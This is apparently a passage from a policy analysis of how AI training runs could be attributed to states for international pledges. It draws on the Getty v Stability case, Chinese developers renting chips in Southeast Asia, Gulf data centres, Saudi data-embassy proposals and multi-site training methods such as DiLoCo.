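In January 2023 the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, an English company, in London. Getty alleged that Stability had copied millions of its pictures to train Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. According to the High Court's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), the model grew out of research at German universities. For the first version, Stability gave two of the researchers remote access to a cluster of chips that Amazon provided outside the UK.

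Getty had to show that the training and development took place in the UK. The law firm Freshfields explains that Getty originally inferred this from where Stability's employees were. Stability replied that none of its UK employees had ever worked on the model and that all its training infrastructure was in the United States. Stability asked the court to throw out the claim, but in 2023 the judge let it go to trial. Slaughter and May lists some of the evidence that raised doubts about Stability's account, including the London-based chief executive's apparent involvement in developing the model and unexplained transfers of data to London from Amazon's American servers.

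In June 2025, shortly before closing submissions at trial, Getty accepted that it had no evidence of training in the UK and dropped the claim. The court therefore did not decide in its November judgment whether training on copyrighted pictures without permission is lawful. It also made no finding on where the training took place, because Stability had not asked for one.

McDonagh (2026), in *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law*, concludes that the claim failed because the computing took place abroad, even though Stability was registered in the UK and had developers there. This supports the idea that location can outweigh nationality in court, but Getty gave up the claim and the court did not rule on it. A copyright claim also depends on where someone made the copies, which can differ from where the computation took place. Stability said that it stored the images on the Amazon cluster and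 copied them into the memory of the chips there, so the two places were the same in this case. If its staff had first downloaded the images to a laptop in London, Getty might have had a claim in the UK, but the training run would still have counted as foreign under the territorial rule.

The case also shows how hard it can be for an outsider to locate a training run. Getty litigated for almost two and a half years over a well-known model without establishing that any of its training happened in the UK. A government that relied on the territorial rule would need routine reports from cloud firms.

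Getty also made an argument that did not depend on training in the UK. UK law forbids importing an article that the importer knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". An article made abroad can count as one if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the model's weights were such an article, since people in the UK could download them. The High Court accepted that an article can be intangible, but held that the weights were not an infringing copy because they had never contained or stored any of the pictures.

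Getty received permission to appeal on this point in December 2025. Tobitt (2025) quotes a High Court judge as saying it has "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models". The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. If Getty wins, UK copyright law could affect training done abroad by applying to the finished model.

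Rättzén (2024), in *Location Is All You Need*, describes the underlying problem as a loophole in international copyright law. Countries disagree about whether developers may train on copyrighted material without permission. A developer can therefore copy the material and train a model in a country that allows it, then sell the model in countries where the same training would have been illegal. Rättzén had not seen any developer relocate for this reason by 2024, and Stability's use of a foreign cluster does not show that it was trying to avoid UK law. The EU has responded by extending its copyright rules to foreign training once the model goes on sale in the EU.

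A pledge based on the territorial rule would have the same loophole, because developers could move training runs to countries with looser rules, as happens with emissions in carbon leakage. Frontier training is harder to move than copying, since few countries have 100,000 suitable chips and 100 megawatts to spare, but a developer needs only one such country to allow it.

### The rule in the five-state example

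In the five-state example, state C counts the whole 5×10^26 FLOP and the other four states count none of it. Suppose C has pledged that no run of 10^26 FLOP or more will go ahead without an outside safety test. C has to learn about the run early, because a cluster that takes 145 days to finish the run passes 10^26 FLOP after 29 days. The best source is the data-centre operator from D, which has equipment within C's reach and knows how many chips the customer has booked. Identifying the customer would lead from the subsidiary in B to the parent in A. C could order the operator to keep the machines off until the developer produced a test result.

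C would find it much harder to make the parent hand over its internal research or explain its plans for the model. When the run ended, the weights could be moved to A or B, and C would have no influence over what happened next, even though a large amount of computation would count towards its total. If the developer then spent another 5×10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning in A, that computation would count towards A. If C had made no pledge, the original run would not have broken any state's pledge, even if A, B, D and E had all made one.

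## Computing capacity rented in the Gulf and Southeast Asia

Many Chinese developers already work like the developer in the five-state example, with staff in one country and rented chips in another. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but until November 2026 its rules left Chinese companies largely free to rent the same chips abroad. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) called this practice perfectly legal. A spokesperson for Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, said the rules allowed clouds outside controlled countries "by design" (Wccftech, *NVIDIA’s Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China’s ByteDance*).

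### How a developer trains on rented chips abroad

The developer signs a lease with a data-centre operator or cloud company. Chinese customers in Southeast Asia have reserved capacity for five to seven years at a time, according to Tan. The operator connects the chips into a cluster, supplies power and cooling, and replaces parts that fail. Industry experts told Asia Times that a developer can also install its own servers in the operator's building.

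The training data then has to reach the cluster. In March 2025, four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 15 hard drives each in their suitcases, according to Huxiu's essay *中国AI大迁徙* ("China's Great AI Migration", 2026). The drives held 80 terabytes of data for about 300 rented servers. Colleagues at home had spent more than eight weeks preparing the data and testing the training program, because mistakes would be hard to fix in Malaysia. The OECD's database of AI incidents includes this use of hard drives in the entry *Chinese AI Firms Evade US Chip Ban by Training Models Abroad* (2025).

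The engineers carried the drives because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. At 100 megabits a second, 80 terabytes takes 74 days. At 10 gigabits a second it takes 18 hours, so a developer with a fast connection doesn't need to carry drives. Huxiu reports that engineers soon stopped travelling and logged in from their desks in Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai.

Once the data is in place, the engineers upload their code, start the run and watch the model's error rate from home. When the run ends, they download the finished model. The engineers on the Malaysian project expected to bring back only a few hundred gigabytes. Even on a slow connection of 100 megabits a second, 300 gigabytes takes less than seven hours to download, so a developer can remove the product of several months' work overnight.

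### Who owns, runs, finances and uses the equipment

The customer, the operator and the owner of the chips often come from different countries. The Chinese technology companies Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models in Singapore and Malaysia in data centres that non-Chinese companies own and run, according to TechSpot's summary of *Financial Times* reporting. In Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, two operators have at least 58% of the working capacity, and one of them, Bridge Data Centres, now belongs to American investors. ByteDance is the largest customer of Johor's Chinese-backed operators.

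The money to buy the equipment can come from the customer or an affiliate. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), a Reuters report, cites company records indicating that an Alibaba subsidiary financed Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company with links to the Singapore cloud firm Megaspeed. A customer can also make the purchase possible without lending money, because a bank may accept the customer's lease as security for a loan.

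*Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes financing documents that Bloomberg obtained about a disputed deal inside China. According to these, a Beijing drone distributor borrowed 200 million yuan to buy 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, and pledged the servers and a rental contract with the AI developer Moonshot as security. The contract was worth 432 million yuan, or about $2 million per server. Moonshot disputes the documents and denies any business relationship with the servers' owner.

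Known leases vary greatly in size. The table lists three that involve Blackwell chips, the Nvidia generation that includes the B200 and B300. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts a B200 at about 2.5 times the performance of an H100. If an H100 performs the 4×10^14 useful operations a second assumed earlier, a B200 performs about 10^15.

| Customer | Location | Blackwell chips | Days to reach 10^26 FLOP |
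|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, Shanghai | Indonesia | About 2,300 | About 500 |
| ByteDance | Norway | 2,304 | About 500 |
| Tencent | Japan | 15,000 | 77 |

Tan, who reports the Indonesian and Japanese deals, considers INF Tech's chips sufficient to fine-tune frontier models but orders of magnitude too few to train new ones. That is fair for the largest models, since a training run the size of Grok 4's would take almost seven years on these chips. But the chips could pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 50 days. So whether such a lease matters to a pledge depends on the pledge's threshold.

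### The growth of Johor

Johor's data centres had 10 megawatts of computing equipment running in 2021 and more than 900 megawatts by the end of 2025, according to Huxiu. Singapore paused approvals of new data centres between 2019 and 2022, and electricity across the strait in Johor costs about half as much. Chinese-backed operators there can turn bare land into a working building in nine to twelve months.

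Contracts have grown faster than working capacity, so customers have reserved far more than operators have built. Caijing's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an August 2026 article on the growing risks of Southeast Asian computing for Chinese firms, cites research that puts Johor's contracted capacity at under 400 megawatts in late 2023 and at over 2.3 gigawatts since then.

These figures include ordinary cloud services and capacity for customers from many countries. Among the largest cloud companies in East and Southeast Asia outside mainland China, Western firms account for 70% of demand and Chinese firms for 30%, according to McKinsey's *Beyond the spillover*. Johor has enough capacity that large training runs could take place there, but its total megawatts are a poor measure of how much training actually takes place.

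### How much foreign capacity Chinese companies rent

Nobody outside the industry knows how much computing capacity Chinese companies rent abroad, because cloud firms don't publish the figure. Researchers estimate it from reported deals and express the result in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that together would have the same peak speed.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter, gave each known or suspected cluster a range of possible sizes and added a multiplier for undiscovered deals. A computer program then repeatedly drew random values from these ranges and added them up. The median total was 1,026,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The biggest uncertainty was the size of one cluster in Johor that involves ByteDance and the American cloud company Oracle.

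King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, set wider bounds of 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower bound comes from reported rentals. The upper bound starts with the 20 million H100-equivalents that the main American chip designers sold from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't rent out their chips leaves 16 million, subtracting the capacity that American frontier developers use leaves 11 million, and further deductions leave 9 million. This is all the capacity on the market for any customer, so it is the most that Chinese firms could rent. King thinks the true figure is probably near the lower bound if the press reports are accurate.

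Later articles repeat a figure of about a million. Huxiu attributes to IFP, an American think tank, an estimate of about 1 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, three quarters of them in Southeast Asia. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, also gives 1 million for 2026 and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because ChinaTalk and King both rely on public reports and probably count many of the same deals. The 2027 forecast predates the new American rule.

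In theory, a million H100-equivalents could support ten simultaneous training runs the size of Grok 4's. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use this capacity for large-scale training, because of transmission delays. One of its readers objected that the distance between China and the data centre should not matter much for training. This seems right, because the chips exchange data with each other constantly during a run, but the engineers only need to send instructions and read the results. Delays would matter if a developer had to combine many small clusters in different places.

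### Training abroad and serving users at home

Chinese companies often train their models in foreign data centres and run them for users in China, which data-centre professionals described to Caijing as a common compromise. Training a large model takes thousands of the best chips in one cluster, and those chips are scarce in China. Running a finished model to answer users' questions (inference) can use weaker chips in smaller groups.

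Renting computing capacity abroad divides a model's computation between two countries, with training in the host state and inference in the home state. Under the territorial rule, only the training run counts, and it counts towards the host state. Inference is excluded because it does not change the weights, even when data centres in the home state carry a heavy load serving millions of users there.

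Some companies also look abroad for inference capacity. Moonshot discussed leasing clusters of 8,000 or more chips in Europe, mainly to serve users, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. Foreign cloud companies also offer Chinese open-weight models on their own initiative. Bresnick (2026) notes in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that at least 16 providers headquartered outside China offer DeepSeek's latest model. A foreign data centre that runs a Chinese model may therefore have had no part in training it.

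### Where Moonshot trained Kimi K3

The best-known dispute over where a model was trained concerns Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters that Moonshot released on 16 July 2026. It scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest American models.

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300s, a Blackwell product. The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3* quotes him as adding that the company "has accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models". He also accused Moonshot of distillation, or training its model on the outputs of an American one.

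News outlets reported the hardware allegation differently. Doina Chiacu of Reuters wrote that Moonshot had acquired the servers and used them in Thailand. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) described two separate acts: obtaining restricted chips illegally, and accessing such chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. Buying the chips without a licence could break American law, but renting them in Thailand was generally legal at the time. Both accounts place the chips in Thailand, but Kratsios said only that Moonshot had "likely" used them for training, and in the remarks quoted above he did not link them to K3.

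Other reporting supports part of his account. Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that Moonshot had trained K3 on Nvidia chips, including Blackwell chips. This makes the claim about the type of chip fairly credible but doesn't establish where the chips were. In November, Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reported that researchers had found "fingerprints" of Blackwell chips in Chinese models. Such fingerprints may identify the hardware, but a chip in Bangkok would presumably leave the same ones as an identical chip in Beijing.

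Moonshot and the Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to Reuters. The next day Lin Jian, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, credited Chinese progress in AI to self-reliance and international cooperation, Caijing reports. He also said China opposed turning technology and trade into political issues. In his statement, he neither confirmed nor denied that Moonshot had trained in Thailand.

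Schwartz reports in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls, opened a formal investigation into Chinese firms' access to American chips. Kratsios had not coordinated his post with the Commerce Department.

The disputed server deal in China does not establish where K3 was trained either. Moonshot allegedly signed it in August, after K3's release, and 32 servers would normally hold 256 chips, which would need more than 12 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. On the public evidence, a strict count by territory could not assign K3 to Thailand or China. The billing records of whoever ran the machines would probably show where the training took place.

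### The Gulf projects

In the Gulf, local partners are usually close to the government, and most foreign partners are American. According to The Decoder, the United Arab Emirates' main AI company, G42, held stakes in Chinese firms, including ByteDance, until the US government made it sell them.

In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. Its first large project is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster. Under the plan, G42 builds it, OpenAI and Oracle operate it, and Nvidia supplies the chips. The partners scheduled the first 200 megawatts, 4% of the campus's planned capacity, for 2026.

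Saudi Arabia's counterpart is Humain, which belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Humain agreed in 2025 to buy chips from the American companies Nvidia and AMD, and announced a 500-megawatt data centre with xAI. It planned to open its first two sites, in Riyadh and Dammam, in early 2026 with up to 100 megawatts each.

The US Commerce Department controls how fast both countries can install chips in these data centres. In November 2025 it authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each. If a GB300 is about as fast as a B200, either allocation could perform more than 10^26 FLOP in about 33 days.

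The projects' stated purpose is more to serve users than to train models. The Commerce Department promoted the Abu Dhabi campus as a base from which American cloud companies could reach the nearly half of the world's people who live within 3,200 kilometres. In Dammam, the American company Groq installed chips designed for inference. Most Nvidia chips, however, can handle both training and inference. At a kilowatt per chip, 200 megawatts would power 200,000 chips like those in the earlier example, which could match Grok 4's training run in about 72 days.

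Under the territorial rule, if OpenAI trained a frontier model at Stargate UAE, the whole training run would count towards the UAE's total, but using the site only to answer users' questions would add nothing. The building, chips and companies would be the same in both cases, so the UAE could not work out its total from a list of data centres.

### Data embassies and the Saudi draft law

A data embassy is a set of servers that one state keeps in another, with legal protection like that of an embassy. Estonia agreed with Luxembourg in 2017 to keep copies of its most important government databases in a Luxembourg data centre. The Luxembourg authorities may not enter the protected area without Estonia's permission.

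Saudi Arabia has proposed extending the idea to commercial computing. In April 2025 its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law for consultation, with three kinds of hub:

| Hub | Who uses it | Role of foreign law |
|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government, for its own purposes | An agreement between the two states gives the site privileges and immunities |
| Extended | An operator with the backing of a foreign government | The foreign state's law applies under an agreement between the two states |
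| Virtual | A cloud provider's customers | The law of a designated foreign state governs the customers' content |

Courts in the designated state could issue orders about customers' content in a virtual hub, and Saudi authorities would help enforce them. A model's training data and weights would probably count as content.

If an American developer trained a model in a virtual hub near Riyadh under American law, the territorial rule would still attribute the run to Saudi Arabia. But the argument from physical control would be weaker, because Saudi Arabia would have promised to limit its own legal powers over what was on the machines. In a private hub, Saudi officials might not be allowed to enter.

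A pledge could instead attribute runs in such hubs to the state whose law governs them. That would fit the legal arrangement better, but both governments would have to accept it. If Saudi Arabia excluded the hub from its total while the United States counted only runs on American territory, neither would count the hub's runs. It would be simpler to keep the territorial rule and require any host to secure inspection rights under the pledge before granting immunity. Saudi Arabia could still switch off the electricity, though that might breach its agreement with the other state.

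### Leases, loans and chip shipments after the November 2026 rule

On 19 November 2026 the United States began requiring a licence to ship advanced chips to foreign data centres that give companies headquartered in China more computing power than about 750 H100s. INF Tech's Indonesian cluster has more than seven times that much.

The market had started to tighten before then. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) and Huxiu both report that early in November Nvidia was telling cloud companies to sell at least 51% of new capacity to non-Chinese customers. Huxiu also reports that Oracle withdrew from a five-year lease with Tencent in Southeast Asia after American officials objected. The lease was worth about $7 billion and covered some 100,000 chips. Three people told Reuters that other Chinese companies hurried to reserve capacity before the rules changed.

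The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reports that Moonshot dropped a contract to lease Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre within days of the announcement. Huxiu had reported that the cluster was intended for K3's successor, with a start date in 2027 at the earliest. If both reports are right, Indonesia lost a planned frontier training run that would have been attributed to it by territory.

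Chip shipments and lending slowed too. *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (Yicai Global, 2026) cites an industry insider who said Nvidia had told partners it would temporarily stop server shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The article also reports that lenders, citing due diligence, delayed a loan extension for a company with a data centre in Malaysia and many Chinese customers. Huxiu reports that loans to some Southeast Asian projects have been frozen.

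Much of this evidence comes from unnamed insiders and covers only about two weeks. It gives little information about clusters that are already running. Data centres with Chinese customers have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to apply for licences and may keep operating in the meantime. The effect on new leases is clearer, because a developer will hesitate to reserve chips that may never arrive.

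Some of the lost training may move to China. Yicai's insider expects Chinese internet companies to build new data centres at home with domestic chips, even if that is slower and less profitable. Scarcity has already made restricted Nvidia chips expensive there. According to Stan, the disputed Moonshot contract set a price roughly 350% above the going American rate. Under the territorial rule, a training run that moved from Malaysia to China would count towards China's total instead of Malaysia's.

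### What the territorial rule records

| Case | Entry under the territorial rule | What the entry omits |
|---|---|---|
| INF Tech's lease | Any large training run counts towards Indonesia | The developer in Shanghai |
| Kimi K3 | Thailand or China, depending on where the run took place | Moonshot's role, if the run was in Thailand |
| Stargate UAE | Training counts towards the UAE; inference counts nowhere | The American companies that operate and use the site |
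| A Saudi virtual hub | Training counts towards Saudi Arabia | The foreign law that governs the content |
| A Chinese model on an American cloud | Nothing, if the cloud only serves users | The model's spread to new markets |

China's official statistics on AI computing capacity leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Caijing reports that the industry ministry put the country's capacity at 2,185 EFLOPS (billions of billions of operations a second) at the end of June 2026. The ministry's shares for eastern, western, central and north-eastern China add up to 100%. ChinaTalk estimates that chips rented abroad make up about 37% of all the computing capacity available to Chinese companies.

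A Chinese pledge based on the territorial rule could therefore leave out many of the country's most important training runs. Malaysia and Indonesia would have to make the same pledge and then find out what foreign tenants were doing. In 2025 Malaysia introduced permits for sending American AI chips out of the country, but the permits provide no information about training on chips that stay.

When the cloud company is American, the United States may know more than the host country does. Tan points out that American surveillance law allows the government to collect information from such companies about foreigners abroad, and that the companies are technically able to monitor their customers' work, though they generally say they don't. If Malaysia required routine reports from its data centres, it would also have the customer's name on file, even though the territorial rule leaves that name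 out of the accounts.

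## Training runs spread over several countries

Some developers already spread single training runs over several data centres, partly because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. These data centres could be in different countries. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates the run across distant sites, from decentralised training, in which many people or companies contribute computing capacity without a central coordinator.

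### Synchronised training over fast links

The simplest way to divide a run is for every site to hold a full copy of the model. Software splits each batch of training data among the sites, and each site works out how the weights should change to reduce the errors on its part. The sites then average these proposed changes, known as gradients, and all make the same update before starting the next batch. The result is much the same as if one data centre had processed the whole batch. However, after every batch the sites have to exchange about as many numbers as the model has weights.

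Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* analyses a hypothetical training run across 23 American sites, connected by 4,800 kilometres of fibre-optic cable and drawing 10 gigawatts in total. The model has 72 trillion weights, and each batch takes about five seconds to process. A signal crosses the network in 24 milliseconds, so distance adds little delay. Sending the gradients takes longer, but with links of 6 petabits (6 million gigabits) a second, the whole exchange takes about 220 milliseconds. The run would take at most 5% longer than on a single site, and the network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centres. Epoch still expects companies to prefer single large campuses until they need about 10 gigawatts.

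Those links would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable, so a synchronised run of this size could span the US-Canada border much more easily than the Atlantic.

### How DiLoCo works

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, is a training method from Google DeepMind that needs far less capacity between sites. One round goes as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same weights.
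2. Each site trains its copy alone on its own share of the data, for up to about 500 batches.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the starting weights to get its overall change.
4. The sites, or a central server, average these changes.
5. The average change updates the starting weights, and every site copies the result for the next round.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) gives the average change as Δ = (1/*M*) Σ (θ_start − θ_m), where *M* is the number of sites, θ_start is the shared starting weights and θ_m is the weights at site *m* after its separate training. If one weight starts at 0.50 at three sites and ends at 0.44, 0.47 and 0.41, the changes are 0.06, 0.03 and 0.09. Their average is 0.06, so plain averaging sets the weight to 0.44. In practice, the update also carries over part of the change from earlier rounds,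 which produces a better model.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that a model with 671 billion weights would take about 5,000 years to train over home internet connections if the computers exchanged gradients after every batch. DiLoCo alone would reduce that to about ten years, because the computers exchange changes only once every 500 batches, which cuts data traffic by a factor of 500. That is still too long, so developers also compress what they send. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) made each exchange more than 146 times smaller by sending only the largest changes, at low precision.

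But the copies drift apart between exchanges, which can make the finished model worse. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight has roughly the same effect as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. A naive extrapolation suggests that 10,000 sites would need six times as many FLOP as a single site for the same performance. In newer work at Google, Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that models of up to 9 billion weights trained in eight separate groups of chips matched conventionally trained ones. Those models are still small, so the penalty for a frontier model is uncertain. If there is one, a FLOP count will somewhat overstate the capability of a model trained this way.

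### The largest known runs

The largest multi-site training runs have probably been for commercial frontier models, but developers publish little about them. Kryś and colleagues list GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as models trained in more than one data centre, with the distances between sites undisclosed. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that the first Gemini model was also trained in more than one data centre. Google trained Gemini 2.5 in several buildings close together. None of these examples shows that a frontier model has been trained in more than one country.

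More is known about the runs in the table. Nvidia's run is the largest documented test of synchronised training over a long distance. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes Google's run, which used links of only 2 to 5 gigabits a second. In the other three runs, the machines communicated over the internet.

| Run | Model size (weights) | Sites | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's Nemotron-4 test | 340 billion | Two data centres about 1,000 km apart | Over 96% of single-site speed |
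| Google's Decoupled DiLoCo test | 12 billion | Four regions of the United States | More than 20 times as fast as conventional synchronisation |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Up to 14, on different continents | Computing 82% of the time |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Up to 20 at a time, at least 70 in all | Computing 94.5% of the time |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 330 contributors' machines, about 60 at a time | 63% of a data centre's efficiency |

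Nvidia used 3,072 chips for its test. In Covenant-72B, each round took 20 minutes of computing and about 70 seconds of communication. INTELLECT-1, an earlier run by the start-up Prime Intellect, needed about 8 minutes of communication for every 38 minutes of computing.

The internet runs are far below any threshold that governments are likely to choose. Training takes roughly six FLOP per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) processed. Covenant-72B processed about 1.1 trillion tokens, so its training took about 4.8×10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of Grok 4's total. However, Epoch estimates that decentralised runs have grown about twentyfold a year since 2020. At that rate, a decentralised run would pass 10^26 FLOP around the end of 2027.

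Epoch expects communication to be less of an obstacle than finding enough chips. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had enough computing power at its peak for a run of about 2×10^25 FLOP in 100 days. A network with as much money behind it as Bitcoin's could manage about 3×10^27 FLOP. Decentralised runs could therefore stop growing before or after they reach 10^26 FLOP. Epoch thinks these runs are unlikely to catch up with the frontier this decade, but such runs could reach a fixed threshold much sooner because it doesn't rise with the frontier.

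### Why reinforcement learning is easier to disperse

In reinforcement learning, some chips generate attempts at a task and others use the scored attempts to adjust the model's weights. The generating chips can be almost anywhere, because each site needs a copy of the model and sends back text, without exchanging gradients with other sites. The copy can be two to five updates out of date, so a site can keep working while it downloads a newer one. A copy of a model with 32 billion weights is 64 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, while an attempt is usually only kilobytes. In pretraining, by contrast, every site changes the weights, and the sites have to reconcile their changes.

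Prime Intellect used this approach to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, with more than 800 machines generating attempts. According to Epoch, those machines used four times as much computation as the ones that updated the weights.

With that ratio, a reinforcement-learning run of 2×10^26 FLOP would use 1.6×10^26 to generate attempts and 4×10^25 to update weights. A government that counted only the updates would record less than half of a 10^26 threshold. Since generating attempts counts as training, the states that host it should record their part too. Estimates based on chip-hours could overstate that part, because chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and so perform fewer operations an hour than chips that update weights.

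### Four ways to attribute the run

Suppose a developer based in state W trains a model with 3×10^26 FLOP, split equally among data centres in R, S, T and U. The server that combines the results is in V. There are at least four ways to attribute the run:

| Method | R, S, T and U, each | V | W | Sum of the entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By each host's share of FLOP | 7.5×10^25 | 0 | 0 | 3×10^26 |
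| In full to every host | 3×10^26 | 0 | 0 | 1.2×10^27 |
| To the state where the run is coordinated | 0 | 3×10^26 | 0 | 3×10^26 |
| To the developer's home state | 0 | 0 | 3×10^26 | 3×10^26 |

Counting each country's share of the computation naturally extends the territorial rule, and the shares add up to the run's total. The figures can be easy to get. In Google's system, each site regularly sends the central server a count of the tokens it has processed, which the developer can convert into FLOP. But the shares may not be known until the run ends, because sites can join and leave. Google's researchers tested this by starting with four groups of chips and at times using as many as sixteen. Shares are therefore better suited to an annual total than to a commitment that governments must meet before training starts.

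If every host counts the full run, the total is four times too large, so this method is useless for calculating a world total or capping national FLOP. It works better for a promise that no large run will go ahead without an outside safety test, since each host only has to check whether the test has taken place. The hosts could accept one another's tests so that the developer doesn't have to take four. They would also need to agree on the minimum share of a run that makes a state a host. Otherwise, a state that hosted 1% of the run, or 3×10^24 FLOP, would have the full 3×10^26 FLOP attributed to it.

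Under either method, a state that hosts one site can delay the run but cannot end it. Conventional synchronised training halts when a site drops out, at least until the developer reorganises the work. Google's newer system continues on the remaining sites. If S switched off its data centre at the start, the other three could finish the run in about a third more time. The argument from physical control is therefore weaker for S than for a state that hosts all the chips.

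The state where a run is coordinated may have very little to do with the training. *Breaking the single datacenter assumption* (2026), from the open-source software foundation CNCF, describes a small demonstration with AI chips in Quebec and Atlanta and the control software on ordinary computers in Frankfurt. Attribution by coordination would make this a German run, although none of the AI chips were in Germany. Google's central server also runs on ordinary processors, so a developer could move it to another country without moving any AI chips. In Epoch's 23-site design, the sites exchange gradients directly with their neighbours, and there may be no central server to locate. A pledge could instead define coordination by where the engineers work, but that would often be the developer's home state.

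The server holds the current weights and the record of each site's contribution, so V could reasonably have a duty to share those records even if the run counts towards other states.

Attributing the run to the developer's home state, W, avoids dividing it, since W's entry is the same whether the run uses one site or twenty. W can also ask the developer for its plans before training starts. But W has no chips to inspect, so it would need the host states to confirm what the developer told it. The method also requires a developer with a clear nationality.

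### Adding the sites together

Suppose all six states have promised to report every run of 10^26 FLOP or more. If each host compares only its own share of 7.5×10^25 FLOP with the threshold, none of them reports the run, even though its total is three times the threshold. V and W have nothing to report either, because they host none of the training computation.

An uneven split produces a different error. If R hosts 1.8×10^26 FLOP and the other three host 4×10^25 each, R reports its part and the others report nothing, so the run appears in the accounts at 60% of its true size.

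Lowering the threshold to 7.5×10^25 FLOP would cover the run split equally among four states, but it would also cover single-site runs that the governments meant to leave out, and it would miss a run divided among more states. It would be better to apply the threshold to the whole run and count only each state's share in its total. R would then report 7.5×10^25 FLOP as its part of a run of 3×10^26. The four entries would still add up to 3×10^26, and every host would know that the run was covered.

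The efficiency loss from DiLoCo would not change this result. Under the same naive scaling that Epoch uses, four sites lose the equivalent of about a quarter of their computation, so this run would perform like a single-site run of roughly 2.3×10^26 FLOP.

To add up the run's computation, R has to learn how much took place in S, T and U. Kryś and colleagues warn that parts of the same run at different cloud companies are hard to recognise unless the companies share information. Before the run starts, the developer could give it an identification number and declare all its sites and their expected FLOP. Each host would then check its own part. Scher and Thiergart suggest that data centres keep registers of their chips' work, and that inspectors rerun some of that work to check the registers. That would be demanding for international verification, but a host checking a commercial developer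 could start with the register and the cloud company's bills.

The whole-run test also helps when some hosts have made no pledge. If only R has pledged, it would still have to report its part of the run or insist on a safety test, even though its own share is below the threshold. R would depend on the developer for the figures from S, T and U.

### Volunteer and blockchain-coordinated runs

The best-documented volunteer projects still have a developer to which a nationality rule could apply, though such projects may seem to lack one. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe how the company Pluralis Research trained Pluralis-8B in 40 days with the help of strangers' computers. Each machine held only some of the model's layers and passed its results to machines holding the next ones. Contributors came and went throughout, with 669 arrivals and 607 departures.

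Pluralis did not own the whole cluster, but it had a great deal of control over the run. Although Avraham and colleagues write that "no single entity owns or orchestrates the cluster", Pluralis designed the model, chose the data, decided which machines could join and assigned each one its layers. It could shut out a contributor by refusing to renew the machine's credentials. It also ran all the machines for the first and last groups of layers, so it could have ended the run by switching them off. On any ordinary understanding, Pluralis was the developer, and its home state could count the run.

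The Covenant-72B training run used the Bittensor blockchain, a public record that no single company keeps, to coordinate and reward participants. Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could take part. After each round, a program called a validator scored the participants' proposed changes to the model and selected up to 20 of them to combine. Covenant AI, which published the model with researchers from the Canadian institute Mila, also acted as a developer. The team chose the architecture and data, adjusted the training when fewer participants joined than expected, and fine-tuned the finished model.

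On average, 24.4 participants submitted changes in each round, and the validator used those from 16.9 of them. Governments would have to decide whether to count the rejected work. Including it could raise the total from about 4.8×10^23 to 6.9×10^23 FLOP, if the rejected participants did as much computing as the others. Counting everything done for the run would be more practical, because a host cannot tell from a data centre's records which results the validator used. The total would then be somewhat high, since there is a case for leaving out work that never changed the weights.

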